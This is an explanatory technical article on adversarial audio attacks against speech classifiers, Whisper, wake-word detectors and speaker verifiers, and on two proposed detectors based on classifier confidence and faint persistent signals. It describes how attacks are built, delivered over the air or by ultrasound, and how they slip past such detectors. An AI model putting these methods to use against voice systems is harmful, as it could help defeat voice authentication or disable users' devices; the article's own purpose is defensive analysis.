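# Detecting adversarial audio attacks from classifier confidence and faint continuous signals

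## What an audio classifier outputs and what an attack adds to the sound

An adversarial audio attack adds a small sound, called an adversarial perturbation, to the input of a machine-learning model. The sound is computed to make the model give a wrong output. A person hears it as a faint hiss or not at all, and the words stay clear. But a voice-controlled device may act on "left" when its owner said "right", and a bank's voice check may accept a stranger.

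Two of the defences researchers have proposed would need only a level measurement and the model's own output. One raises an alarm when the model is unusually confident about a very quiet input, and the other when a faint signal never stops. Whether they would catch an attack depends on what the model computes from a sound and how faint the attacker's addition is.

### From samples to class probabilities

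A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at fixed intervals. Each measurement is a sample, here a number between −1 and 1, where 1 is full volume. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 samples a second, so one second of sound is a list of 16,000 numbers. In *AudiDoS*, Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) trained and attacked a classifier on a public set of 105,829 such one-second recordings, each of a person speaking one of 35 common English words.

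Many systems transform the list of samples before the model receives it. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes the usual steps. Software picks out the stretches that contain speech, filters out high frequencies and cuts the result into short overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long. At 16,000 samples a second, a frame holds 320 samples, and if a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds, one second gives 99 frames. A Fourier transform then measures how much of each frequency a frame contains, giving 161 values for 320 samples, one every 50 Hz from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Each frame's values form one column of a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Two more steps imitate human hearing. A mel filter groups the frequencies into bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and a logarithm compresses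 the energy in each band.

Multiplying a barely audible hiss by ten shifts the logarithm as much as multiplying loud speech by ten, so a faint attack that is negligible beside a spoken word can still change the features of a pause considerably. Some classifiers take the waveform directly instead of a spectrogram, including the networks attacked in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019).

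Whatever the input format, the last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Take a classifier with three words and scores of 3, 1 and 0.

| Word | Score | e^score | Probability |
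|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| no | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| stop | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

The classifier outputs "yes" with a confidence of 0.844, where confidence is the probability the model assigns to its top prediction. Confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores, so adding 5 to all three scores changes nothing, while doubling them raises the confidence in "yes" to 0.98. An attack that moves the scores to 1, 3.5 and 0 changes the output to "no" with a confidence of 0.90, although a listener still hears "yes".

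The probabilities also sum to 1 for every input, including silence. A classifier with no class for "nothing here" therefore divides all of the probability among the words it has, and it can assign most of it to one word even when the evidence is weak. A confidence of 0.9 does not mean that the model is right nine times in ten.

### How small the added sound is

Amplitude is the size of a sample regardless of sign. A waveform swings above and below zero, so its plain average is a poor measure of its level. Engineers instead use the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the mean of the squared samples. Levels span a huge range, so they are expressed on a logarithmic scale. A level in decibels relative to digital full scale (dBFS) is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the amplitude, where full scale is 1. Full volume is therefore 0 dBFS, and everything quieter is negative. Halving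 an amplitude lowers the level by about 6 dB, and dividing it by ten lowers the level by 20 dB.

| Amplitude | Level in dBFS | Steps in 16-bit audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −34 | 655 |
| 0.005 | −46 | 164 |
| 0.002 | −54 | 66 |
| 0.0005 | −66 | 16 |

Even the faintest of these signals spans 16 of the 32,768 steps that 16-bit audio has on each side of zero, so the recording format can easily represent them. That doesn't mean they can be distinguished from the noise floor, the sound that remains when nobody speaks and nothing happens.

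The difference between a signal's peak and RMS levels depends on its waveform. A sine wave that peaks at 0.005 has an RMS level 3 dB below its peak, random noise spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005 has one nearly 5 dB below, and a signal that only jumps between those two extremes has an RMS level equal to its peak. Some instruments also set 0 dBFS at the RMS level of a full-scale sine wave, which makes their RMS readings 3 dB higher than the formula above. A detector's threshold is therefore ambiguous unless its designer states which convention it uses.

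Gong and colleagues measure the loudness of their perturbation relative to the speech it covers. A perturbation that peaks at 0.01 is −40 dBFS, but they report it as −33 dB because their speech clips peak at about −7 dBFS on average. For comparison, they note that 30 dB is roughly the difference in level between normal speech and the background noise of a quiet room.

### The perturbation and the attacker

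Write the original recording as x and the perturbation as δ, both lists of the same length. The model receives x + δ. The attacker keeps δ small by fixing a perturbation limit ε and requiring that no sample of δ exceed it in size:

|δ_n| ≤ ε for every sample n

With ε = 0.005, each of the 16,000 numbers in a one-second clip may change by at most 0.005 in either direction. (*AudiDoS* uses ε for the perturbation itself and a script E for the limit.) The limit caps the perturbation's peak and therefore also its RMS level, which can never exceed the peak.

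A common way to find a harmful δ is projected gradient descent. It starts from the clean recording and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each sample to most increase the model's error. It moves each sample a small fixed step in that direction, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats. These fixed steps tend to push many samples to the limit, so δ is often nearly as loud on average as ε permits. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure as one of its two main test attacks.

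Computing the gradient requires the model. In the scheme of Abdullah and colleagues, a white-box attacker has perfect knowledge of the task, the preprocessing, the feature extraction, the network with its weights, and the decoding. A grey-box attacker knows some of these components. A black-box attacker knows only the task, for instance that the target transcribes English, and a "no-box" attacker does not know even that. Without the weights, attackers can send the target many inputs and estimate the gradient from its outputs, or compute δ on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

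Studies disagree on how well an attack transfers from one system to another. Abdullah and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks on voice systems almost never transfer, even between two copies of one system trained separately with the same architecture, data split and random seeds. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) describes a perturbation computed on the recogniser DeepSpeech that caused significant transcription errors on a recogniser with a different architecture. The attacks' goals may explain part of the disagreement. Abdoli and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred better in untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong output, than in targeted attacks, which succeed only with the output the attacker chose.

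An attacker may know the model without knowing the detector, or the reverse. An attacker who knows both can try to fool them together, which makes the attack adaptive.

An attacker who edits a file controls every sample of δ, but loses that control when the sound is played through a loudspeaker. The signal then fades by about 6 dB per doubling of distance in open space, picks up echoes, and passes through an imperfect speaker and microphone. The limit ε therefore describes the file that the attacker plays. The signal that reaches the microphone, and so any detector, has a different shape and may be much fainter.

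### Classifiers, speech recognisers and speaker verifiers

A classifier gives one list of probabilities per clip, and its confidence is a single number. The other two common kinds of voice system work differently, so a rule about confidence has to be adapted for them.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text of any length. In the design that Abdullah and colleagues describe, the model produces a probability distribution over all characters for every 20-millisecond frame. The most likely characters from successive frames might spell "llo-ockk" for the spoken word "lock". A decoder then searches many possible sequences for a likely transcription. Other recognisers produce text one token (a word, part of a word or a character) at a time, with a probability distribution for each. Neither design gives a single confidence value, so a detector could use the average over the tokens,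 the lowest value, or the probability of the whole transcription, and these can disagree.

A speaker verifier checks a claimed identity. As Bai and colleagues set it out, the system condenses a test recording and an enrolment recording of the known speaker into two lists of numbers, computes how similar the lists are, and accepts the speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An attack pushes the score across that line, to let an impostor in or to lock the rightful speaker out. The output is a score with no probability attached, so the nearest thing to confidence is the distance from the threshold. (Speaker identification, which picks one speaker out of a list, outputs a distribution over speakers and behaves like a classifier.)

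Some services return only the winning label, although the model behind them calculates a probability for every label. The model's operator can still read those probabilities, but a customer who sees only labels cannot run a confidence rule.

### The two rules and where they come from

The quiet-confidence rule, a label used here because the idea has no established name, compares the model's confidence with the loudness of the input and raises an alarm when the confidence is unusually high for that loudness. A faint recording of a word contains little evidence about which word it is, so one would expect the model's probabilities to spread over several candidates. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to one word on a nearly silent clip, something other than speech may be causing the high score.

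The persistence rule, also a name used here for convenience, is based on the sound rather than the model's output. It raises an alarm when a faint signal is present in every frame or lasts unusually long. An attacker cannot know when the user will speak, but can continuously play a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on many different inputs, so that it overlaps whatever the user says. Unlike speech, this perturbation has no pauses, but the noise of a fan or refrigerator has none either, so the rule could flag that too.

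Both ideas appear in a short passage of *AudiDoS*, in which Gong and colleagues introduced an always-on attack. They suggest watching for "a spurious high probability despite the small decibel of the input" or detecting a continuous signal of small amplitude. They tested neither approach and left defence to future work. No earlier work appears to state either rule, and no experiment appears to test either one as stated.

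There are reasons to doubt the quiet-confidence rule even before testing it. The rule depends on the loudness of the whole input, which during an attack usually includes someone speaking at a normal volume. A perturbation 30 dB below the speech raises the total level by only about 0.004 dB, so the clip does not count as quiet and the rule does not fire. It could fire only when the user speaks faintly or when the model processes the perturbation on its own. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* says that adversarial inputs can produce a wrong label with higher confidence, but this is a general remark and not about quiet inputs. An attacker can also choose to avoid high confidence. In the method of Abdoli and colleagues, the attacker sets a parameter κ that determines how far the wrong class's score should lead the others. In a three-class model, a lead of 0.1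 over both rivals gives the wrong class a probability of 0.36, while a lead of 5 gives it 0.99.

The persistence rule has an even narrower basis. Gong and colleagues justify it by the fact that the current version of their attack plays continuously, but a later version would not have to.

Several published detectors resemble the quiet-confidence rule but do not test it. The closest is probably the one in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues, 2020), which looks inside the network for groups of units with higher activation than normal inputs produce. On two attacks it reached an AUC of up to 0.98, where AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial input above a random harmless one. This supports the broad idea that attacks cause unusually high activation somewhere in a model, but the detector measures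 internal activations rather than output confidence and does not account for loudness.

Other detectors test how easily noise changes a prediction. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) adds increasing amounts of random noise to the audio until the prediction changes, and flags inputs that need little noise. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (2021) adds noise to a speech recogniser's scores just before they reach the decoder.

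### Detecting, removing, resisting

A detector only decides whether an input looks adversarial. Purification tries to remove or mask the perturbation, then passes the result to the model. Adversarial training changes the model by including attacked examples in its training data, so that perturbations have less effect on it.

Bai and colleagues describe the trade-offs among defences for speaker verification. Adversarial training requires generating attacks and retraining every model that needs protection. Purification needs neither retraining nor an alarm threshold, but it processes every recording, including harmless ones, and can degrade them. Their purifier mixes learned noise into each input and takes about 14 milliseconds to process each second of audio. Detection leaves harmless recordings unchanged, but its alarm threshold may need to change with the model and the kind of input.

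Detecting an attack also does not settle how the device should respond. Refusing flagged input defeats an attack that hides a command for the device to carry out. But *AudiDoS* is a denial-of-service attack, meant to stop the device from understanding its user. If the detector blocked every flagged command, the device would still not work, although the user would have a reason to look for the loudspeaker playing the attack.

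## Which attacks leave a faint or lasting trace

Gong and colleagues proposed both rules for their own attack. Other attacks use other sounds, so a detector's designer has to decide which attacks it should catch. A defender can observe how loud the added sound is at the microphone, how long it lasts, and how it affects the model's output. The five attacks below differ in all three, and only the first is faint and continuous by design.

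### An always-on perturbation

In *AudiDoS*, a white-box attacker leaves a phone near a voice-controlled device and plays one second of computed noise on repeat.

Gong and colleagues first tested the attack offline, on about 12,000 one-second recordings of single words. Their classifier, a small convolutional network adapted from a model called SoundNet, got 3.4% of the clean recordings wrong. Its error rate rose steeply with the perturbation limit when the perturbation was in perfect step with each recording:

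| Perturbation limit | Level relative to the speech | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −19 dB | 95.1% |
| 0.02 | −27 dB | 89.3% |
| 0.01 | −33 dB | 77.7% |
| 0.005 | −39 dB | 51.4% |
| 0.001 | −53 dB | 18.2% |

A real user starts speaking at an arbitrary point in the loop. Shifting the perturbation in steps of 100 milliseconds to imitate this lowered the error rate by about ten points, to 78.0% at a limit of 0.02 and 63.2% at 0.01. Random noise with the same limits caused error rates of 30.7% and 24.2%. Peak level therefore can't be used to distinguish the perturbation from the noise, although the perturbation's error rate is more than twice as high.

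The 78% figure in the paper's summary comes from a separate over-the-air test. A Nexus 5X phone or a SoundCore2 portable speaker stood in for the user and played 100 commands from about 30 cm away, while a second phone beside the classifier played the attack.

| Stand-in for the user | Limit | No attack | Random noise | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus 5X | 0.01 | 37% | 37% | 68% |
| Nexus 5X | 0.02 | 37% | 48% | 78% |
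| SoundCore2 | 0.01 | 20% | 36% | 72% |
| SoundCore2 | 0.02 | 20% | 48% | 74% |

The 78% figure is the highest of four results, and the classifier in that set-up got 37% of the commands wrong even without an attack. With 100 commands per test, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 10 points. The gap between 48% and 78% is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 74% and 78% could easily be.

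Gong and colleagues report the limit in the file but not how loud the attack was at the microphone, which would be the most useful number for someone building a detector. The attacking phone was much closer to the microphone than the simulated user was, so the perturbation may have been louder relative to the speech than the −27 dB of the offline test. They say the noise was audible to someone very close to the phone who knew what to listen for.

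They also attacked DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser, after training one copy on audiobooks and another on TED talks. They measured the damage by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. On audiobooks it rose from 23.6% to 97.8% at a limit of 0.01, without alignment. But random noise at the same limit raised it to 85.9%, so most of the damage came from the recogniser's poor tolerance of any noise. The perturbation was only 20 milliseconds long. Standard signal processing implies that a pattern repeating every 20 milliseconds has energy only at multiples of 50 Hz. This should make it easier to find than ordinary hiss, but mains hum falls on the same frequencies in much of the world.

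The persistence rule suits this attack well because the noise is present in every frame. The case for the quiet-confidence rule is weaker than expected, given that the same paper proposed it. The perturbation activates units throughout the network so that those responding to the spoken word no longer stand out. That objective doesn't favour a particular wrong word or a high probability, and Gong and colleagues publish error rates but no confidences. There is a more direct reason to expect a detector of unusual internal activation, like the one Akinwande and colleagues built, to work here.

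### A short clip that empties the transcript

Whisper, a family of speech recognisers from OpenAI, stops transcribing when it outputs an end-of-text token. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a 0.64-second clip that makes Whisper output this token first, leaving the transcript empty. They digitally added the clip to the start of each recording and limited its amplitude to 0.02 (−34 dBFS). The clip's energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so it probably sounds like static.

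The attack used a separately computed clip for each of eight Whisper models. On a test set of audiobook recordings whose transcripts averaged about 18 words, the clips emptied between 97.8% and 99.7% of the transcripts, while a random clip had no effect. The same clips emptied at least 92.4% of the transcripts for TED talks, BBC television and a set of volunteers' recordings. They were much less reliable when Whisper translated speech into English. For French, they emptied 99.9% of the translations on the smallest model but 10.5% on the largest one tested. The recordings that still produced text were mostly long, and Whisper dropped many of their words.

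Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested how quiet such a clip can be by lowering the limit step by step on two of the smaller models, using TED talks.

| Perturbation limit | Peak level | Empty transcripts, small.en | Empty transcripts, tiny.en |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −34 dBFS | 95.4% | 100% |
| 0.01 | −40 dBFS | 94.2% | 100% |
| 0.005 | −46 dBFS | 97.9% | 100% |
| 0.0025 | −52 dBFS | 9.4% | 74.2% |
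| 0.00125 | −58 dBFS | 0% | 4.1% |

The attack on small.en largely fails when the amplitude limit drops from 0.005 to 0.0025, a difference of only 6 dB. A detector would therefore have to detect clips at −46 dBFS to protect small.en, and a few decibels lower to protect tiny.en. The clip can also be shorter. At a limit of 0.005, a 0.4-second clip emptied 94.8% of transcripts on small.en and 80.4% on tiny.en, while a 0.2-second clip emptied only 4.0% and 21.6%.

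These thresholds are rough. Wong and Shen used 250 test clips and ran most experiments once. The same settings on tiny.en (0.4 seconds, a limit of 0.005, at the start of the recording) gave 80.4% in one experiment and 99.5% in another, so differences of 20 points may mean little. Larger models may also need a louder clip, because Raina and colleagues found that larger and multilingual versions of Whisper tended to resist better as the clip became shorter or quieter.

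In both studies, the clip comes before the speech, so the speech doesn't cover it. But the clip lasts only about 0.64 seconds (64 frames, at one frame every 10 milliseconds). Many harmless recordings also begin with half a second of hiss before anyone speaks, so a persistence rule sensitive enough to flag the clip would flag them too.

The quiet-confidence rule is hard to apply to this attack. The attacker trains the clip to raise the probability of the end-of-text token, so confidence is probably high, although neither study reports the probabilities. But the recording as a whole is not quiet, because someone speaks at normal volume after the clip. Applying the rule only to the opening static wouldn't help much either, since "nothing to transcribe" is the right answer for that stretch.

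The clearest sign is an empty transcript for a recording full of speech. A separate speech detector could flag this without measuring any faint noise, though neither study tried it. An attacker could partly evade such a check with clips that let Whisper output some text before stopping, which Wong and Shen also trained. On tiny.en at a limit of 0.00125, these clips gave a word error rate of 97.0%, compared with 37.5% for a random clip, but only 8.8% of the transcripts were empty. On small.en the training did not converge, and a clip at that limit had no effect.

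They tried two simple ways of processing the audio before recognition, both on tiny.en with a clip at 0.005. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, reduced the share of empty transcripts from 100% to 35% with a 7 kHz cutoff and to 37% with a 6.5 kHz cutoff, without making clean speech harder to recognise. A 7.5 kHz cutoff had almost no effect. A 5.5 kHz cutoff protected less than the 7 kHz one, although it removes more of the clip, which may again reflect the single runs.

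Every transcript stayed empty after mu-law compression, which telephone networks use to store each sample in 8 bits. Mu-law's levels are closest together near zero, about 0.0004 apart at an amplitude of 0.005, so a faint clip comes through nearly unchanged.

### Half-second pulses disguised as everyday sounds

In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues computed half-second sounds that resemble birdsong or a phone notification. Each sound is universal and targeted. They attacked a speaker identifier with ten enrolled voices and a command recogniser with ten words.

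In an office and an apartment, a loudspeaker 2.6 to 2.7 metres from the microphone played the pulses at 50 to 55 dB SPL. The speech was at about 60 dB SPL and the room noise at about 40. dB SPL measures sound in the air, where 0 dB is roughly the quietest audible sound, and converting it to dBFS requires the microphone's sensitivity. The attack succeeded on 89.3% of 675 recordings against the speaker identifier and 89.9% of 675 against the command recogniser.

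These pulses are only 5 to 10 dB quieter than the speech, which makes them far louder relative to the speech than a perturbation in *AudiDoS*. They escape suspicion because of how they sound. Quieter pulses can also work. In a room with 41 to 43 dB of background noise, the attack succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts at 50 dB and 32 of 50 at 45 dB.

In a moving car, the attack would be even harder for any detector based on sound level to catch. Road and engine noise averaged 64.7 dB SPL, and the pulses, played at only 55 to 60 dB, still succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts on the speaker identifier and 39 of 50 on the command recogniser. Adding the pulses to that noise raises the total level by only about 0.4 to 1.3 dB, less than the noise itself varied during the drive.

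The persistence rule has little to measure when a sound ends after half a second. The attacker may have to repeat the pulse so that it coincides with a command, but recognising a repeated birdsong is a different task from detecting a faint, continuous signal. Li and colleagues mention that the attacker could instead disguise the perturbation as continuous noise, such as ventilation or a car engine. The persistence rule could then detect the attack, but it could also flag real fans and engines.

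The attacker directly raises the probability of the chosen class, so the wrong answer may well be confident, but the input again includes normal speech. The pulse can also work in a pause between words, where about 0.16 seconds of perturbation was enough to change the identified speaker in a preliminary test. Long sentences are harder to change. On the recogniser DeepSpeech, the effect of one pulse usually faded after two or three words, and a longer command needed a second pulse.

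Li and colleagues also tested filtering, and their results show that the low-pass filter's success on Whisper generalises poorly. On the command recogniser, the attack success rate was still 98.0% after either a 2 kHz low-pass filter or MP3 compression. On the speaker identifier, MP3 compression cut the attack success rate from 98.9% to 26.3%, but it also cut the system's accuracy on harmless speech from 98.0% to 52.6%.

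### Music that blocks the wake word

A voice assistant normally ignores what it hears until a small model on the device detects a wake word such as "Alexa". In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) attacked this model with synthetic guitar music. They had no access to Amazon's model, so they built an imitation from its published design, used the imitation to compute the music, and played the music to a real Amazon Echo. In tests with 100 samples, the Echo's detection rate for spoken wake words fell from 92% to 10%, and its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, fell from 92.5% to 11.0%.

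The music is easy to hear. It played at 40 to 70 dBA (decibels weighted for the sensitivity of human hearing), compared with 70 dBA for speech and 20 dBA for the background. Across all distances and angles, the Echo responded in 20 of 270 attempts with the music at 70 dBA and in 107 of 270 with it at 40 dBA. The attack did not work below 40 dBA.

The Echo responded to its wake word 89 times out of 90 while real guitar music played at 70 dBA, but only 4 times out of 90 while the adversarial music looped at the same level and distance. Adversarial music that began one second before the wake word blocked every attempt, while music that began one second after it blocked none. An attacker who can't predict when the user will speak therefore has to keep the music playing.

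That makes the attack persistent but not faint. A persistence rule with a low ceiling on amplitude would miss it, and raising the ceiling would set off an alarm whenever someone turned on the radio. The quiet-confidence rule doesn't work either, because the attack makes the detector output "no wake word", which is the correct output for most of the day.

### Ultrasound that becomes audible inside the microphone

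Li, Zeng and colleagues, in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation*, describe VRIFLE, an attack from 2024 that reaches the microphone as ultrasound, above the range of human hearing. The perturbation m(t) changes the strength of a carrier tone at frequency f, typically about 25 kHz:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

A perfect microphone would output s(t), and a filter would then remove it, because it contains only ultrasound. Real microphones also output a small amount of s², the square of the input. Squaring the expression gives

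s² = ½ + m(t) + ½m(t)² + a component near 2f

The filter removes the last component, but m(t) is now at audible frequencies, so it passes into the recording. A person in the room hears nothing, while the software receives the perturbation like any other sound, along with some distortion from the m² term.

This removes the usual reason for keeping the perturbation faint. Li and colleagues set no limit on its loudness and can make it longer than the half-second pulses of earlier work. They report a range of up to 10 metres, compared with 2.7 metres for AdvPulse and 2 metres for FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition. A single perturbation silenced 27,531 recordings that were not used in training, and another altered 18,956. The attack can also change the transcript to the attacker's command while suppressing the rest of what the user says. It requires a clear line from the transmitter to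 the microphone, and the attacker needs access to the same kind of recording device to model its response.

Neither rule fits this attack well. The perturbation plays while the user is speaking, so the input is not quiet, and the perturbation does not have to be faint or continue afterwards. The carrier would be better evidence than what either rule uses, but ordinary speech recordings don't preserve it. Capturing a 25 kHz tone requires more than 50,000 samples a second and a filter that lets the tone through, while speech systems commonly take 16,000.

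### What each rule could detect

The entries below are deductions from the published properties of each attack, not test results.

| Attack | Sound in the recording | Persistence rule | Quiet-confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on perturbation | Faint noise in every frame | Yes, though fans and other steady noise look similar | Only when the user speaks very quietly or not at all, and only if the wrong output is confident |
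| Short clip before speech | About 0.4 to 0.64 seconds of static, down to −46 dBFS or slightly lower | Hardly: the clip is over before the speech starts | Unlikely: the model may be confident, but normal speech follows the clip |
| Half-second pulse | A brief everyday sound, sometimes below the background noise | No, unless the attacker disguises it as continuous noise | No: it plays over speech at normal volume |
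| Adversarial music | Audible guitar music, often looping | Only at low volume, and then harmless quiet music also triggers it | No: the input is loud and "no wake word" is a normal output |
| Ultrasonic delivery | Audible-band sound of any level that nobody in the room heard | Little: it can stop when the command ends and need not be faint | No: it plays while the user speaks |

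## Flagging confident predictions on quiet input

Gong and colleagues describe the quiet-confidence rule in one sentence and don't define how high the probability or how low the signal level should be. A working detector needs both thresholds, and each depends on the other. A confidence of 0.97 may be ordinary for a word at conversational volume but unusual for one barely louder than the microphone's noise.

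### Measuring the level

The detector cuts the incoming sound into windows as long as the classifier's input, here one second, and computes the RMS level of each:

L(x) = 20 · log10( √( (1/N) Σ x_n² ) )

N is the number of samples in the window, here 16,000. The logarithm is undefined for a window of zeros, so the software raises any level below a floor, such as −100 dBFS, to that floor. Gong and colleagues instead measure loudness by the largest sample, or peak. The peak suits a perturbation with a fixed limit, but a light switch clicking in an empty room raises it far more than the RMS level, so a detector that used the peak could misclassify that window as loud.

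The detector has to measure the input level before any other processing. Many devices have automatic gain control, which turns up quiet input. If it raises a hiss at −54 dBFS by 30 dB, a detector placed after the gain control measures −24 dBFS, a normal level for speech.

Feature normalisation hides the level in a similar way. Multiplying a recording by g multiplies the energy at every frequency by g², which adds the same constant, 2 ln g, to every value in a log-mel spectrogram. Some systems subtract each band's average over the clip, which removes the constant. Apart from small rounding effects, such a system assigns the same probabilities to a recording at −20 dBFS and a copy turned down to −50 dBFS.

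### Deciding what counts as unusual

The designer collects harmless recordings from the kind of device and room where the detector will work, including distant speech, fans, television and empty rooms. The classifier processes each one, and the designer sorts the resulting confidences into groups by level, for instance 10 dB wide. The threshold T_g for group g is a high quantile of the confidences in it. With α = 0.01 it is the 99th percentile, so about 1% of the harmless recordings in the group exceed it. For a new window x in that group, the rule is

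alarm if c(x) > T_g, where c(x) = max_i p_i(x)

The detector should check only the quiet groups, because a quantile flags the top 1% of every group by construction, and in the loud groups that 1% consists of the most clearly spoken words. It should also skip windows that the classifier labels as silence. Many command recognisers have a class for silence or background noise, and a confidence of 0.99 in that class is correct for an empty room. The 35-word classifier of Gong and colleagues has no such class and outputs a word for every input.

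```
# once, on harmless recordings
for each recording x:
    g = group(level(x))            # level of the raw signal
    p = classifier(x)
    if g is quiet and top_label(p) != "silence":
        add max(p) to confidences[g]
for each quiet group g:
    T[g] = quantile(confidences[g], 1 - alpha)

# for every new window x
g = group(level(x))
p = classifier(x)
if g is quiet and top_label(p) != "silence" and max(p) > T[g]:
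    raise alarm
```

Because the rule skips windows labeled as silence, α is the false positive rate among quiet windows that the classifier labels as words. If the classifier labels one harmless quiet window in ten as a word, the detector flags about 0.1% of all harmless quiet windows.

Probabilities near 1 are hard to compare. If the computer rounds the confidences of many harmless recordings to 1, no new window can exceed the threshold. The log-odds of a confidence c, ln(c / (1 − c)), can still distinguish such values if the software calculates them from the raw scores. The log-odds are 6.9 for a confidence of 0.999 and 11.5 for 0.99999.

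### An invented example with four windows

Suppose the detector checks only windows below −50 dBFS, and the confidence threshold for windows from −60 to −50 dBFS is 0.95. These numbers are made up.

| Window | RMS amplitude | Level | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and unsure: a fan in an empty room | 0.002 | −54 dBFS | "up", 0.31 | No alarm |
| Quiet and confident: a perturbation while nobody speaks | 0.002 | −54 dBFS | "left", 0.99 | Alarm |
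| Loud and confident: a user beside the device | 0.1 | −20 dBFS | "stop", 0.99 | Not checked |
| Quiet but genuine: a user in the next room | 0.003 | −50.5 dBFS | "stop", 0.97 | False alarm |

Raising the confidence threshold to 0.98 would flag the attack but not the genuine command, but only because the attack has a higher confidence in this example. If the two confidences were equal, no confidence threshold could separate them.

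### Does quiet input make a model less certain?

The argument for this rule is that faint speech carries less evidence. A microphone adds noise at a roughly constant level, so if the noise is at −70 dBFS, speech at −20 dBFS is 50 dB above it, while the same speech at −60 dBFS is only 10 dB above it. But the evidence available to the classifier depends on this margin, not on the speech level alone. With a good microphone in a silent room, a word at −50 dBFS can be 30 dB above the noise, and a confident prediction is then reasonable. Low volume is even less of a reason for low confidence if the classifier uses normalised features, because it can't distinguish a quiet recording from a loud one with the same margin.

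Tests on whispering suggest that recognisers often transcribe genuine quiet speech accurately. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed dictation to eleven commercial and open recognisers. Whisper, which they ran themselves, had a word error rate of 8.3% on speech in a quiet room and 10.1% on whispers, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had 6.9% and 5.0%. One person read all the messages, only 16 of them in a whisper, and the whispered texts were different from the others, so small differences in error rate mean little. The study measured errors, not confidence, but a recogniser that gets 90 to 95% of whispered words right is probably confident about many of them.

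A designer could reduce false alarms of this kind by measuring each window's level relative to the recent background instead of full scale. If the background is at −75 dBFS, the command from the next room is about 25 dB above it. An always-on perturbation is part of the background, so a confident word in a window no louder than the background would be suspicious. This version also appears to be untested.

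#### Overconfidence

The rule also assumes that a model with little evidence spreads its probability over several classes, which neural networks often don't do. When a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.9, it is right about 90% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks were often much more confident than accurate. Dividing all the raw scores by one number, chosen on separate data, removed much of the gap.

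The quiet-confidence rule can still work when a model is poorly calibrated, because its thresholds come from the confidences the model produces. If harmless recordings in a group reach a confidence of 0.97, that group's threshold rises accordingly. The rule becomes unreliable when harmless quiet recordings already have confidences near 1, because an attack's confidence can't be much higher.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) gave a mathematical reason to expect high confidence on unfamiliar input. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear. If an input is multiplied by a large enough factor t, the scaled input stays within one linear piece as t increases further, and each class's score has the form a_i·t + b_i. The gaps between scores then usually grow linearly with t, and the top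 probability approaches 1.

Whether this result applies to quiet sound depends on the input format. Turning down a waveform moves it towards zero, while the proof concerns inputs moving away from zero. At exactly zero, the scores depend only on constants inside the network and may be close together or far apart. In a log spectrogram, however, lowering the level by 60 dB subtracts 13.8 from every natural-log energy value, so near-silence can lie far from the speech in the training data. The floor under the logarithm limits this distance, and including recordings of silence in the training data would also help.

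#### Confidence under attack

Abdoli and colleagues' parameter κ already lets an attacker keep the wrong output's confidence low. The old and new classes have equal probabilities at the point where the label changes, so an attacker who stops there stays below any threshold above 0.5. Attackers who use a loudspeaker have a reason to give the wrong class a larger lead, because echoes and microphone noise may erase a small one. The rule may therefore work better against attacks played through the air than against edited files.

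For an always-on perturbation, the classifier's confidence when nobody speaks is what matters. The attacker optimises the perturbation in combination with speech, so the output for the perturbation alone is a side effect. Anyone with the classifier and perturbation of Gong and colleagues could measure this confidence in a single run. *DistriBlock* (2023), a detector for speech recognisers, is based on the opposite expectation, that adversarial input makes the output more uncertain.

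### What Whisper outputs for silence

The speech recogniser Whisper often outputs a fluent phrase when its input contains no speech, which researchers call a hallucination. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, attribute this to its 680,000 hours of training audio from the internet, where silence, noise and music may come with unrelated text.

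Whisper's built-in filter discards a segment if the probability of a special no-speech token exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1.0. The second condition is a lenient confidence test, because an average of −1.0 corresponds to a typical token probability of e^(−1), or about 0.37.

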